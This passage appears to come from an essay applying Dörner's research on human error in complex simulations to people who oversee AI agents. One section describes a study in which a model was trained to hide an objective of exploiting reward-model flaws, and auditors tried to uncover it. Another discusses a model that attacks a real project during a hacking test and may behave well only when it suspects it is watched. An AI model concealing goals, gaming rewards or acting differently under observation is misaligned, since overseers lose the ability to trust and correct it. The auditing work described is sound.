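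Funke adds that even a false model can help people control a system, as long as the values stay within a limited range. This suggests that an operator can manage without a hypothesis only if feedback comes quickly, familiar situations recur, and mistakes do little enough harm that the operator can learn from them. An operator who has watched the same customer-service agents for a year may know by instinct which requests will confuse them. When the company replaces the underlying AI model, that instinct may be wrong, and the operator will have no way to tell which parts of it are still right.

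Auditors have much less use for such instincts. They usually don't stay long enough to develop them, and they have to convince other people. An auditor can't recommend that a company switch off an agent only because something feels wrong, though the feeling may be a good reason to investigate.

### Four teams and a planted objective

Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find the cause of an AI model's behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, they trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, and asked four teams to investigate the model.

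The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws. As a result, the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong.

The researchers had to check their hypothesis before they could set it as a puzzle. The model might only have picked up odd habits, or it might have learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked. If it had only picked up habits, it should show only the habits that training had rewarded. But it also exploited flaws that it had read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is strong evidence for the broader objective.

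The four teams had to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

Between them, the successful teams searched the training data for texts that could have taught the model its odd behaviour and wrote messages designed to make it reveal what it would normally conceal. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret, such as a part that becomes active when the model deals with a particular subject.

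A team that reported only the chocolate would have made a correct observation without forming a hypothesis. The developer might then have trained the model to leave chocolate out of its recipes, and the model would have gone on exploiting flaws in reward models in dozens of other ways. A team that suspected the real objective could have looked for texts about reward models in the training data, picked out a flaw that nobody had tested, and checked whether the model exploited it. If it didn't, the team would have had to revise its hypothesis.

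The experiment shows that such an inquiry can succeed, but four teams are too few to show how often it would. The teams differed in their members as well as their access, so access may not explain all of the difference in their results. They were also playing a game in which there was something to find. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether its strange behaviour has one cause, many small ones or none worth reporting, and nobody can reveal the answer at the end.

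### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

An auditor can sometimes test an explanation by rerunning the same events. Suppose that during a test of its hacking skills, an AI model attacks a real, unrelated software project.

The model may have attacked because it took the project for part of the exercise and did not realise that its actions could affect a real person. To test this explanation, the auditor can replay the scenario with an added statement that the project belongs to a real person who is not involved in the test. If the explanation is right, the model should attack less often. The auditor can also ask the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If it answers yes but attacks just as often after reading the statement, ignorance of the harm is not a convincing explanation.

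Such a result would count against the obvious explanation but not quite rule it out. The model may not have believed the statement, since a made-up exercise could contain the same one. To test this, the auditor could give the model better evidence that the person was real and see whether the attacks became less frequent. They could also compare the replays in which the model expressed doubt with those in which it did not, although a model may have doubts it doesn't express.

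A similar difficulty would arise if a newer version of the model attacked less often in the replays but said more often that it was being tested. It might be better behaved, or it might be behaving well because it suspected it was being watched. An auditor who reported only the drop in attacks would be choosing one of two explanations that fit the number, which is the same kind of mistake the team with the tsetse flies made.

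Overseers of AI can replay a situation, which the mayors of Lohhausen couldn't do. A mayor had only one town and might ruin it by experimenting. An auditor with a copy of the model and a record of the situation can start again as often as necessary, preferably in a closed environment where the model can't reach anyone. But the auditor has to change only one thing at a time. If they name the real person and shorten the instructions in the same replay, they won't know which change made the difference.

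One replay of each version is not enough, because a model can act differently each time. Suppose it attacks in six out of ten runs with the original wording and in four out of ten with the new fact. The difference could easily be chance. If the counts are 600 and 400 out of 1,000, the new fact almost certainly matters.

An auditor can also explain away the result of a replay. If the attacks continue, an auditor who likes the original explanation can always say that the model wasn't convinced, and repeat this each time the model is given stronger evidence. Before the first run, the auditor should therefore write down which result would make them give up the explanation, and show this to a colleague who favours a different one.

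## Dörner's explanation: protecting a sense of competence

Dörner thought that many seemingly different mistakes, such as vagabonding between problems, retreating to the telephone boxes and turning a dial too far, stemmed from how well people expected to cope. He first sketched this idea in his 1983 Berlin lecture, as a theory of how people choose what to work on. By 2022 it had become a theory of motivation, in which people make many errors because the errors help them feel capable.

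### Which intention a person acts on

People usually have several things to do and can work on only one at a time. Sometimes they plan the order, but often they trust that the right thing will occur to them at the right moment. Dörner noted that this generally works, as when someone remembers at a quarter to six that they still have to buy bread.

To explain such thoughts, he assumed that people keep a constantly changing memory of their intentions. For each intention it holds the present state of the problem, the goal, the importance, the deadline, the time the work will probably take, and the estimated effectiveness, which is the person's own estimate of the chance of solving the problem. Together these determine the intention's selection pressure, and the person works on whichever intention has the highest pressure at that moment. The lecture gives the pressure as

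min[ w / (1 + exp(−a(t − T))), w / (1 + exp(−b(T − t))) ]

Here w is the importance, t is the present time, T is the deadline, and exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The pressure is the smaller of the two fractions. Before the deadline this is the first fraction, which rises along an S-shaped curve, and afterwards it is the second, which falls. The values a and b determine how steeply the pressure rises and falls. A letter due tomorrow therefore has a higher pressure than an equally important one due next month, and one due last year has almost none.

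Dörner called this an outline and said he had left out part of the mathematics for lack of space. The printed formula doesn't quite match his description. He wrote that the pressure peaks shortly before the last moment when the person can still get the job done, but the formula puts the peak exactly at T, where both fractions equal half of w. His drawing of the curve also marks two points, the deadline and the latest time to start, while the formula contains only one.

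Dörner also said that estimated effectiveness enters into a and b, but he did not say how. The direction of its effect follows from the rest of the theory. He held that setbacks lower an intention's pressure, so that another intention may take over. In the formula, a larger a means a lower pressure before the deadline, so a must rise when estimated effectiveness falls. The same reasoning applies to b after the deadline.

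### A mayor with three problems

In an invented example, a mayor wants to find training places for school leavers (importance 10), improve transport (8) and retile the swimming pool (6). All three deadlines are five months away. The mayor initially puts the chance of success at 0.8 for each problem. Every attempt fails, and each failure lowers the estimate for that problem by 0.2. The example also assumes that a equals 1 minus estimated effectiveness. This rule is not Dörner's, but it is the simplest one that makes a rise as estimated effectiveness falls. All the attempts happen in one afternoon, so the deadlines come no closer.

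| Attempt | Pressure: training places | Pressure: transport | Pressure: pool | The mayor works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 2.15 | 1.61 | Training places |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2.15 | 1.61 | Transport |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.61 | Pool |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.72 | Training places |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.72 | Transport |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.72 | Pool |

The mayor changes topic after every setback and by evening has worked on every topic twice. This is thematic vagabonding, even though the mayor has believed all along that the training places matter most.

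A second mayor starts with the same estimates but loses only 0.01 with each failure. This mayor keeps trying to find training places until the sixth failure, then turns to transport. By then the first mayor has made two attempts to find training places. If the problem takes four attempts to solve, only the second mayor will solve it.

Dörner reported the same contrast from his own computer version of the theory. Changing only the estimated effectiveness produced either a calm, orderly sequence of work or one that jumped about. The sequence was orderly only if the estimate was high and stayed high. He compared the estimate to self-confidence and said that his participants differed in this.

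### The telephone boxes again

Dörner said that a low estimate can lead to either encapsulation or jumping, but he did not say what decides between them. The example suggests an answer. Suppose the first mayor could also work on the telephone boxes, a problem with an importance of only 2 but an estimated effectiveness of 0.9. Its pressure is 0.76, far too low to matter at the start. After five setbacks, that is the highest pressure of any problem, so at the sixth attempt the mayor turns to the telephone boxes instead of the pool. The work goes well, so the pressure does not fall, and the mayor keeps working on them.

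On this reading, discouraged people keep switching tasks as long as everything they try is difficult, and stay with one once they find it easy. Which of the two faults they show would then depend more on the tasks available than on the kind of person they are.

The formula also implies that a deadline should bring people back to the more important problem. At the deadline, T, every unfinished intention has a pressure of half its importance, whatever the person's chances of success, so the pressure to work on the training places would be five times the pressure to work on the telephone boxes. But someone told only to make a town prosper has few such deadlines.

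### Helplessness and the emergency reaction

Some people's estimate of their own competence collapses while other people's hardly moves. Dörner's explanation was that some people are better at thinking in metaphors. Faced with an unfamiliar economy, people who are good at this picture money as water flowing between containers. They might work out how a factory makes refrigerators by considering the steps in rolling a cigarette. Such comparisons are rarely quite right, but they give people a first idea of what to ask. Dörner thought that the ability to make them depends on having many concrete memories connected by abstract ideas. His unsuccessful participants kept complaining that they couldn't think of anything, and he believed that people in this position soon feel helpless.

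In Dörner's account, helpless people think less and become readier to act. They plan as little as possible, take the first course of action that looks usable and stop coordinating what they do. They fall back on what they have done before and keep beliefs that experience contradicts, because working out something new or revising a belief takes thought. Dörner called this the emergency reaction. It would explain ad hoc measures and the refusal to give up a bad hypothesis.

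As part of the emergency reaction, people become more ready to respond in ways that hardly depend on the situation. Dörner named three such responses: attack, flight and giving up. In an attack, a person tries to destroy whatever stands in the way. When output fell at a simulated factory, for example, some participants threatened the workers with execution for "sabotage". Flight is any movement away from the problem, including changing the topic. People who give up accept that they can't influence what happens.

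Dörner set the probability of an emergency reaction at 1 minus estimated effectiveness, so someone who sees a 30% chance of success would have a 70% chance of reacting this way. He expected mainly attacks while the probability of a reaction was low, and more flight and resignation as it rose. On this account, an operator who shouts at the engineers would still have some hope of success, while one who no longer opens the incident reports might have very little. Dörner didn't specify in the lecture how many decisions or how much time the probability covers, so researchers would have to settle that before they could check the figures.

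Dörner regarded the reaction as a relic. He said that acting fast without much thought helps against a sabre-toothed tiger, but not when danger signals arrive by telex and on a screen.

### From an estimate to a need

In the 1983 theory, a low estimate of their own competence makes people less likely to choose a task and more likely to react as in an emergency. The theory doesn't assume that people want to feel competent. Dörner added that assumption later in PSI theory, which treats competence as a need comparable to hunger.

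Meck (2013), in *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement*, a doctoral dissertation at Bamberg with Dörner as its first examiner, works out what the need does to the choice of intentions. In her version, the strength of a motive is

(strength of the need + importance × urgency) × (epistemic competence + heuristic competence)

Epistemic competence is a person's confidence in the methods they already know for a situation. Heuristic competence is their confidence that they can work out a method when they don't already know one. Complex problems are new almost by definition, so people facing them have to rely mainly on heuristic competence.

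Unlike other needs, the need for competence can also be partly satisfied by success of nearly any kind. Sleep doesn't relieve hunger, but a person who can't solve a mathematical problem may feel more capable after a pleasant evening with a friend. Meck quotes Dörner's remark that life becomes bearable through an occasional retreat into a substitute world, such as stamp collecting, model railways or breeding ornamental fish. The retreat does no harm if the person comes back encouraged. But the original problem remains, so the relief doesn't last, and somebody who keeps putting off looking for a job may spend more and more time on a hobby.

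Dörner and Güss describe three needs as tanks. Approval and friendliness fill the tank for affiliation, correct predictions fill the one for certainty, and successes of any kind, even those unrelated to the task, fill the one for competence. When the competence tank runs low, arousal rises. The person gets ready to act, decides quickly, and thinks and remembers in less detail, and so overlooks side effects and long-term consequences. The person also looks for ways to refill the tank.

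Many errors protect a person's sense of competence. Someone who never checks a measure can't find out that it failed, a detailed plan makes the future seem under control, and a drastic decision shows that one can do something. The person feels relief immediately, before the damage appears. Dörner and Güss write that these are not really errors, because they keep the person emotionally stable. Meck similarly calls such behaviour "competence-rational", as opposed to behaviour that serves the task. But it still makes sense to call them errors, because the tribe in Moro starves anyway.

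Dörner and Güss assign a motive to each of the 24 errors they list. They name competence alone for 14 and competence together with certainty for two more. For another two, including the hasty drilling of wells, they cite time pressure, which isn't one of the three needs. These assignments fit poorly with their general claim that participants made all these errors to preserve a feeling of competence.

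### Limits of knowledge and attention

Other psychologists have explained human error mainly by limits on what people know and can attend to. Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour in 1983, as summarised by Dörner and Güss. At the skill-based level people act automatically, as when riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level they recognise a situation and apply a rule they have learned. At the knowledge-based level the situation is new and no rule fits, so they need a mental model to work out what to do. People make mistakes at this level because they lack knowledge or mental resources.

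James Reason built on these levels, and in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* he illustrates them with medical cases. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has misapplied a rule. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know kidney patients need one has made a knowledge-based mistake. Doctors can make any of these errors without trying to protect a sense of competence.

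Reason regards errors as side effects of useful abilities. People need limited attention to act coherently, but it also makes them prone to distraction and information overload. Long-term memory holds small theories instead of bare facts, which helps people make sense of the world but also gives them tunnel vision and leads them to look for evidence that confirms those theories. A mayor who asks only how many young people have refused a job may simply be using memory in the normal way.

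The two accounts overlap. Dörner's theory of intentions also assumes a limit on how much people can process at once, because people who could do everything at the same time wouldn't have to choose. Reason, in turn, adopted several of Dörner's patterns. His 1990 classification, as outlined in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, lists thematic vagabonding, encysting and the emergency reaction as mistakes of poor performers. Johnson writes in *GEMS*, a lecture slide on the same classification, that people who vagabond or encyst don't recognise that they are failing and don't face the consequences.

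Which cause matters more is still disputed. Dörner and Güss say their main finding is that the errors come mostly from motives and emotions, not cognitive limits. That is a strong conclusion to draw from watching people and judging afterwards why they acted as they did.

### Two overseers

Suppose a company puts a new manager in charge of the software agents that handle its refunds. The manager has succeeded in every previous job but knows almost nothing about these agents. An engineering colleague who helped build them knows them thoroughly but constantly worries about failing.

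Dörner's 1983 theory predicts that the manager will pick an important problem, stay with it through setbacks and seldom panic. The manager may still fail to solve it. Dörner and Güss add that people who overestimate their chances tend to apply a familiar procedure without asking whether it fits, so the manager may work steadily for weeks on the wrong cause. If the failures become impossible to ignore, the manager's confidence should fall and the other errors should appear.

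On Rasmussen's and Reason's account, the manager, like the junior doctor, will overlook adjustments that nobody has mentioned, starting on the first day. Being confident won't give the manager the missing facts, and it may do harm, since overconfidence is also on Reason's list.

Meck's version of the theory predicts that the engineer will have few problems with a fault they have repaired before, because their epistemic competence is high. With an entirely new fault, that knowledge helps less, and their low heuristic competence becomes a problem. They may then jump from one possible cause to another, or spend the day improving a dashboard that already works.

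Reason would expect the engineer to make mistakes with a new fault too, as anyone would, but to start with a better idea of how the agents work. He thinks stress makes an error more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. He also warns that the best people can make the worst errors, but he says this is because they try out new techniques and often supervise several things at once and get distracted.

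The two accounts' predictions therefore differ most clearly when a fault is new and frightening. If Dörner is right, the anxious engineer may do worse than the ignorant manager, which should hardly ever happen if knowledge matters most.

To test the two explanations against each other, researchers could give some overseers an hour's instruction about the agents and let others spend the hour succeeding at an unrelated puzzle. Dörner and Güss hold that unrelated successes also fill the competence tank, so the puzzle should reduce vagabonding and encapsulation. On the rival explanation, only the instruction should help much. The puzzle group's results would distinguish the explanations better, because the instruction might also make people more confident.

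### Tests of the theory

Dörner admitted in 1983 that his computer model produced behaviour that looked human, but that he didn't yet know whether it could predict anything. Dörner and Starker later tested this in *Should successful agents have Emotions?* by comparing 20 people with 20 simulated agents that ran on PSI theory. Each controlled a robot on an island for two hours, or an equivalent time for the agents. They had to collect as many nuggets as possible while keeping the robot running by finding water and fuel and avoiding damage.

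Eight measures, such as the number of places visited and the number of breakdowns, gave similar average profiles for people and agents. Dörner and Starker report a canonical correlation of .88 but don't say how they matched people with agents. This statistic is calculated from the weighted combinations of two sets of measures that agree best, so it tends to be high when there are many measures and few cases. A similar number of breakdowns also doesn't show that people and agents broke down for the same reasons.

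They then ran the same 20 agents with the emotional adjustments switched off, so that arousal and the detail of the agents' thinking stayed at a medium level. These agents broke down significantly more often and found far fewer nuggets. This result counts against concluding from Dörner's work that overseers should have no emotions. Acting fast and thinking in less detail when feeling incompetent evidently helps on an island where a robot may run out of fuel. It may do harm mainly where damage builds up slowly and out of sight, as it did in Tanaland, but the island experiment didn't compare the two kinds of task.

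Meck studied people directly, using a simulation called DeltaClash. In it, one group farms a river delta while another mines gold in the mountains, and both have to keep their shared region stable. She ran it five times with members of different professions, such as police officers and people from industry. Each run had two groups of four to six people and covered 18 simulated years in three hours. She watched two participants per run, ten in all, and recorded how each one protected their sense of competence.

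She used six categories: interpreting information inexactly, planning superficially, acting instead of thinking, shutting out signs of failure, escaping to a refuge and conforming to the group. Each participant combined some of these, but none showed all six. Because certain combinations recurred, she described seven types, including "the buddy" and "the drawing-board acrobat". She based these types on only ten people, so they are at most a suggestion for further research.

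The more serious problem is that Meck had sorted the behaviours into these categories beforehand, by the function she supposed they had for competence. She recorded superficial planning as a behaviour that served competence, so she could hardly have identified cases with another cause, such as a participant being tired or never having learned to plan. Meck also drew up the hypotheses, observed the participants and interpreted the results herself. Her study shows that the theory can describe a wide range of behaviour in one vocabulary, but it was unlikely to reveal errors in the theory.

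### Inferring a motive from the behaviour

Dörner and Güss face the same difficulty when they attribute a team's late first decision to a wish to protect its sense of competence. If the delay is the only evidence for that wish, the explanation adds nothing to the observation.

The theory also fits opposite outcomes, so it can't be used to predict which one to expect. Dörner and Güss write that a low sense of competence makes people cautious and hesitant, but that it also raises arousal, which makes them decide quickly. They can therefore explain a team that waits for 90 minutes as easily as one that acts at once. Apparent confidence is similarly ambiguous, because someone who says "we know that already" may feel competent or may be hiding that they don't.

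Inferring a motive from behaviour is sometimes reasonable. A man who drinks three glasses of water is probably thirsty, and thirst is a real explanation because it lets us predict other behaviour, for example that he would pay for a fourth glass and turn down a dry biscuit. Likewise, the wish to feel competent has to predict something other than the error it is meant to explain.

Ballistic action, which means taking measures without checking their results, would be a good test of this explanation. If people avoid checking because they fear bad news, we would expect them to check a predecessor's measures more readily than their own, since a predecessor's failure doesn't reflect on them. We would also expect them to check more readily when a colleague hints that the results are good. People who are too busy to check, or who never think of it, should neglect their own measures and a predecessor's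 about equally.

Researchers also need to measure the sense of competence separately. Dörner and Güss propose using questionnaires and physiological measures in future studies. They also mention questionnaire research where people's reports of everyday mistakes overlapped with how they rated their own worth and functioning. This gives the explanation some independent support, but people who make many mistakes have good reason to rate themselves lower.

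It would be more convincing to ask participants every few minutes how likely they think they are to succeed, and then see what they do next. The 1983 theory predicts that a person's estimate will fall before they change topic, and that it will have fallen further before a retreat into resignation than before an outburst of anger. If people jump between topics just as often while their estimates are high, something else must be the cause, perhaps forgetting or goals that they never made clear.

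## How well the experiments support the catalogue

Dörner's catalogue of errors could be right even if his explanation for them is wrong. People may jump from problem to problem for reasons other than a wish to feel competent. But other psychologists who work with the same simulations have also questioned how Dörner's group found the patterns, and whether the group could tell good participants from poor ones.

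### Patterns found after the fact

The Lohhausen researchers looked for differences between the mayors who had done best and worst. Comparing two groups on enough measures will turn up some differences by chance. If 100 measures have nothing to do with success, about five will still differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. Buchner notes that many of the concepts that separate good from poor participants were rather ad hoc and lacked the statistical foundation of an established psychological test, but adds that they may still be valuable for theory.

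Leaving out the middling mayors also makes a pattern look more closely tied to failure than it is. Suppose that 3 of the 12 best mayors have some bad habit, as do 5 of the next 12, 7 of the next 12 and 9 of the 12 worst. The habit is three times as common among the 12 worst mayors as among the 12 best, but only twice as common in the worse half of the whole group as in the better half. Someone who predicted that every mayor with the habit would end up in the worse half would be wrong about 8 of the 24.

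Another problem is that the researchers measured self-confidence, which correlated substantially with success in Lohhausen, only after the participants had finished governing. Buchner reports that Funke later compared questionnaires given before and after such a task, and the later answers matched performance much more closely. People were probably remembering how well they had done. Buchner also suggests that confidence may have helped in Lohhausen because mayors had to get all their information by questioning the experimenter, so shyness alone could have made a mayor do badly.

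Dörner and Güss partly answer the charge of hindsight. Researchers who study real disasters usually start from the accident and work backwards, which Dörner and Güss call outcome sampling. They instead watched participants during the simulations, so they could note a decision before knowing how the session would end. This is better, but the observers still judged for themselves what counted as an error. It would be more convincing to define a pattern in advance, look for it in a new group and then see who fails.

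### The green turtles

Another objection is that no two participants face the same task. *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* (Funke, 1995) points out that an experimenter controls only the starting values. After a year, a mayor who began by building houses governs a different town from one who began by raising taxes. If one of them then attends less to unemployment, the reason may be that their town has less of it.

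Dörner concluded that the usual experiments were the wrong tool, and in 1989 he illustrated this with a parable in which small green turtles from outer space have invaded the earth. They drive through pipes in little shuttles and polish the walls wherever they find dust. They stop at red lights and go at green ones. Sometimes they seem to sleep, and sometimes they move about restlessly, as if searching for something.

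Scientists put the turtles in a box, vary the dust and the lights, and apply analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides up the differences in behaviour among possible causes. The colour of the light accounts for 15% of the variance, and what the turtle did just before accounts for another 11%. The scientists still don't know why the turtles behave as they do, while a researcher's daughter, who has played with the turtles for a long time, has developed a good model of them.

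The turtles are finite state automata, which means they have a limited number of internal states and respond to a signal differently depending on the state they are in. Suppose a searching turtle always responds to a green light and a resting turtle never does. The light seems to have a moderate effect when averaged over both states, but this is wrong for each state. Similarly, a mayor might investigate complaints while confident and change the subject when discouraged. A researcher who averaged over the whole session could conclude that complaints made little difference to that mayor.

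Funke replied that Dörner had confused a way of analysing data with a way of doing research. He argued that experimenters don't have to use analysis of variance and can also test models of a process that unfolds over time. In *Komplexität und Problemlösen* (2025), Wendt, Holt and von Stockhausen quote a later passage in which Funke and a co-author call the parable a caricature that mainly shows the weaknesses of bad experiments, in which researchers collect data without a theory.

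Funke also proposed two remedies for the problem of separate paths. Researchers can run the simulation without any intervention and allow for the changes that would have happened anyway. They can also reset it more often, so that each participant gets several attempts from the same starting point.

Resetting the simulation works well for a cold store but wouldn't work for Tanaland, because a famine that takes seven years to develop can't occur if the simulation restarts every six months. Dörner's method of studying single cases may explain those cases fully, but it doesn't show whether others work the same way. Such cases are a good source of hypotheses about overseers, but experiments are needed to find out how widely those hypotheses hold.

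Dörner and Funke came close to this position in 2017, in their first joint paper after more than 40 years of controversy. They agreed that experiments had successfully tested hypotheses, and that thinking aloud, introspection and historical case studies could add new insights. They accepted that experimental control gets harder as a task becomes more complex. But they wanted laboratory tasks to stay complex enough for the typical failures to appear, and objected to calling a test "complex" if people can solve it just by varying one thing at a time.

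Their paper lists thematic vagabonding and insufficient control of hypotheses among those typical failures. Dörner's most persistent methodological critic therefore accepted that they occur. But the paper presents no new data on them, so it does not resolve the objections about measurement.

### Scores that change on repetition

The same person often gets very different results when governing the same town twice, and Funke cites several studies that found this low stability. This is a problem for the catalogue, because if luck largely decides who counts as a good mayor, some of the habits that distinguish good mayors are also due to luck.

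Part of the instability is harmless, because people learn from their first attempt and the second is no longer the same test. Funke's answer to the rest was better experiments, and there is evidence that this can work. A doctoral thesis, *On the relationship between psychometric intelligence and decision making in dynamic systems*, obtained reliable scores in three microworlds. It attributes the earlier instability to the methods of particular studies, not to microworlds themselves. It also found that performance in the three was related beyond what intelligence explained, so some people seem to be better at such tasks in general.

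That ability may not carry over to every task. Funke describes research by Strohschneider in which the same people managed Moro and an abstract system called VEKTOR. Their results on the two did not correlate significantly. Some researchers regard dependence on the situation as a characteristic of complex problem solving. If they are right, one bad session is poor evidence that a person will vagabond or overcorrect elsewhere.

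### Who decides what counts as good government

The researchers gave the mayors of Lohhausen only a vague goal but judged them by measures the researchers had chosen themselves. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, argue that a vague goal makes any such measure questionable. They also acknowledge a dilemma, since researchers need a clear goal to compare people fairly, but people with real problems seldom have one.

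Even when a simulation has a clear goal, the results can misrepresent how well participants performed. In the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory, Süß, Oberauer and Kersting at first found no link between participants' intelligence and the factory's financial results. Funke explains that when they analysed the task, they found that every participant was losing money on each shirt, so the better ones could increase the losses by selling more.

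Suppose one manager loses €5 on each of 100 shirts, a total of €500. A second manager cuts the loss to €4 a shirt but sells twice as many, and so loses €800. The second has improved both sales and profit margin, the two things a manager can improve, but has the worse balance. When the researchers used the sum of the improvements in sales and margin as the score instead of the balance, it correlated significantly with participants' capacity for processing information.

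A catalogue based on the financial results would have ranked these two managers in the wrong order and might have listed the second manager's habits as errors. The Lohhausen researchers could have made the same kind of mistake, because they had far more variables to weigh. This is less of a worry for Tanaland, where the goal was to improve people's lives and a famine was clearly a failure.

### The dispute over intelligence

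Early studies found that scores on standard intelligence tests did not predict how well people controlled a simulation. Dörner and other pioneers concluded that the tests measured "test intelligence", which they considered of little use in real life, and that complex problems required a separate ability. The Lohhausen researchers said that good control depended on staying calm and switching easily between analytic and more holistic thinking.

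Later results were less clear. Putz-Osterloh and Lüer had people run the Tailorshop for 15 simulated months and gave some of them a diagram of how nearly all the variables were connected. Intelligence correlated slightly with success among those who had the diagram and not at all among the others. One explanation was that an intelligence test, like the diagram, supplies all the necessary information, while people without the diagram first have to find it. But Funke then tested people with a wider range of intelligence than students normally have, and found that intelligence predicted success with or without the diagram. Earlier researchers may have missed the link because their participants were all fairly intelligent.

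In Strohschneider's study, all seven scales of an intelligence test correlated significantly with success in Moro, even though Moro hides much of what participants need to know.

The best summary is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and Süß and Kretzschmar report its main figures. A correlation of 0 means no relationship between two measures, and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of variance they have in common.

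| What the studies compared | Average correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence and all types of simulation | 0.43 | 18% |
| Reasoning and all types of simulation | 0.47 | 22% |
| General intelligence and very small artificial systems | 0.58 | 34% |
| General intelligence and realistic simulations | 0.34 | 12% |

The early claim that intelligence does not matter is therefore wrong. The link is weakest, however, for the realistic simulations that Dörner cared about. Süß and Kretzschmar give two reasons. People can use what they already know to run a realistic firm, which helps them whatever their intelligence. Scores from realistic simulations are also less reliable, which lowers any correlation according to a standard formula:

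observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the simulation score)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. Researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.51 if the simulation score has a reliability of 0.8, but only 0.36 if its reliability is 0.4. Low reliability may therefore explain some of the early null results.

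Süß and Kretzschmar also ran two studies, with 137 students in the Tailorshop and 152 in a simulated forestry business. Of the aspects of intelligence they tested, only reasoning, especially with numbers, was a relevant predictor of performance. Knowledge of the particular system also helped. They see too little evidence that solving complex problems is a separate ability.

The results hold for experienced people too. Birney and Beckmann, in *Moderators of learning and performance trajectories in microworld simulations*, tested 142 experienced managers. Those who reasoned better differed in how they learned from the simulation and coped with its complexity. Of 16 other factors, such as disposition and motivation, only an orientation towards performance goals made a further difference to how the managers' performance developed. This is some evidence against Dörner's view that errors come mainly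 from motives and emotions, although the study did not measure his five patterns.

However, a Swedish thesis on Moro, *Ett dynamiskt perspektiv på individuella skillnader av heuristisk kompetens, intelligens, mentala modeller*, found that strong problem solvers did not have a lower risk of failure if they also set themselves higher goals. An intelligent aid worker who tries to double the herd, for example, can still ruin the pasture.

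The patterns may still be real, because an error can be common even if people who reason better make it less often.

### Warning sign or symptom

In Lohhausen it remained unclear whether participants' bad habits caused the town's decline or resulted from it. This matters to anyone who wants to use the patterns as early warnings. If vagabonding comes before the damage, a supervisor who notices it can step in, but if it appears only once things have gone wrong, the supervisor could already have seen the trouble in the results.

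The Swedish psychologist Anders Jansson used the Moro simulation to study this question in the early 1990s. Dörner and Funke list seven kinds of failure that he described. Participants reacted directly to the latest results, worked unsystematically and did too little to check their assumptions and strategies. They seldom reflected on their own approach, gathered information selectively, made decisions selectively and jumped from topic to topic (vagabonding).

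Jansson's thesis, *Strategies and maladaptive behaviours in complex dynamic decision making*, reports that most participants still performed unsatisfactorily when given more specific and concrete goals. Many of them used maladaptive strategies, which seemed to lead to further maladaptive behaviour and then to bad results. Jansson therefore regarded some behaviours as precursors of failure that others had taken for its consequences. His main evidence was that participants who later did badly had received the same kind and amount of information as those who did better, so they had not failed simply because they knew less.

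That doesn't quite settle the matter, because two participants can receive the same kind and amount of information when only one has reason to panic. Each might receive ten figures about cattle, for example, but one set can be much more alarming.

Funke made a related objection in *Some Pathologies in the Study of Pathologies* (1995), arguing that participants in Moro keep learning how they are doing, so researchers cannot observe their bad habits without the influence of their results. He also criticized Jansson for not measuring what participants knew about the system or how they thought it worked. Misunderstanding the groundwater, for example, might make a participant both behave erratically and fail, even if the erratic behavior did not cause the failure.

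Funke's most damaging criticism is that two of Jansson's maladaptive behaviours had identical sets of indicators but led to opposite results. If the same observations count as evidence for both, researchers can't say which of them precedes failure. Funke added that a model in which bad habits lead to bad results, with no influence in the other direction, is itself an example of linear thinking, and so perhaps "pathological" too. Behaviour and results probably affect each other. In Dörner's own theory, setbacks lower a person's confidence, and low confidence leads to more errors.

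Funke found Jansson's case unconvincing. "Unproven" is probably fairer, because the objections show only that Jansson had not ruled out the opposite order, in which poor results cause the habits. Researchers could test which comes first by giving every participant the same reports during the first simulated year, whatever the participant decides, and letting the simulation respond only after that. Nobody's habits in that year could then be a reaction to their own success or failure. If those who vagabonded in the first year did worse later, vagabonding would be a genuine warning sign.

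Until somebody does this, a supervisor who sees an overseer jumping between problems has reason to ask why, but no basis for predicting failure.

### Managers, aid workers and students

Most participants in these experiments were students, and experienced people might avoid their mistakes. In one of the earliest tests of this, Reither compared technical advisers who had about ten years' practice in developing countries with postgraduates just starting their first mission. Both worked in groups of three to manage a simulated country called DAGU. Funke reports that the advisers considered a wider range of actions and were readier to decide from the start. However, they used only standard strategies and did not adapt when conditions changed, which Reither called the "blindness of the specialists". Both sets of groups did terribly, and after 20 simulated years starvation had drastically reduced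 the population.

This might mean that the advisers had learned little of use in ten years, or that what they knew did not help them in the simulation. Funke does not settle which explanation is right.

Schaub and Strohschneider found that managers achieved better results than students on average in the Moro simulation. The managers explored the situation more thoroughly and adapted more cautiously to its demands. But they were 25 years older on average, so general life experience may explain the difference just as well as management experience.

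Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviews 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997 and finds mixed evidence on expertise. Aid professionals with six to eight years' experience handled conflicting goals better than postgraduates and got better results. Business students did better in a property game than in one about oil tankers, where their studies presumably helped them less. Practice at the task itself has clearer benefits, as nearly all the studies that examined it found an improvement.

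Experienced people also fail in groups. Twenty management groups ran a simulated company called Manutex, and the errors attributed to such groups resemble those Dörner described. They include having no adequate plan of action, reacting instead of anticipating, and failing to learn from experience because of stereotyped knowledge. The last error is similar to what Reither saw in the advisers. This list shows that managers make such errors too, but not that they make them as often as students do.

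Experience therefore seems to help most when the new task resembles the old one, and it can do harm when the resemblance is only superficial.

### One example per error

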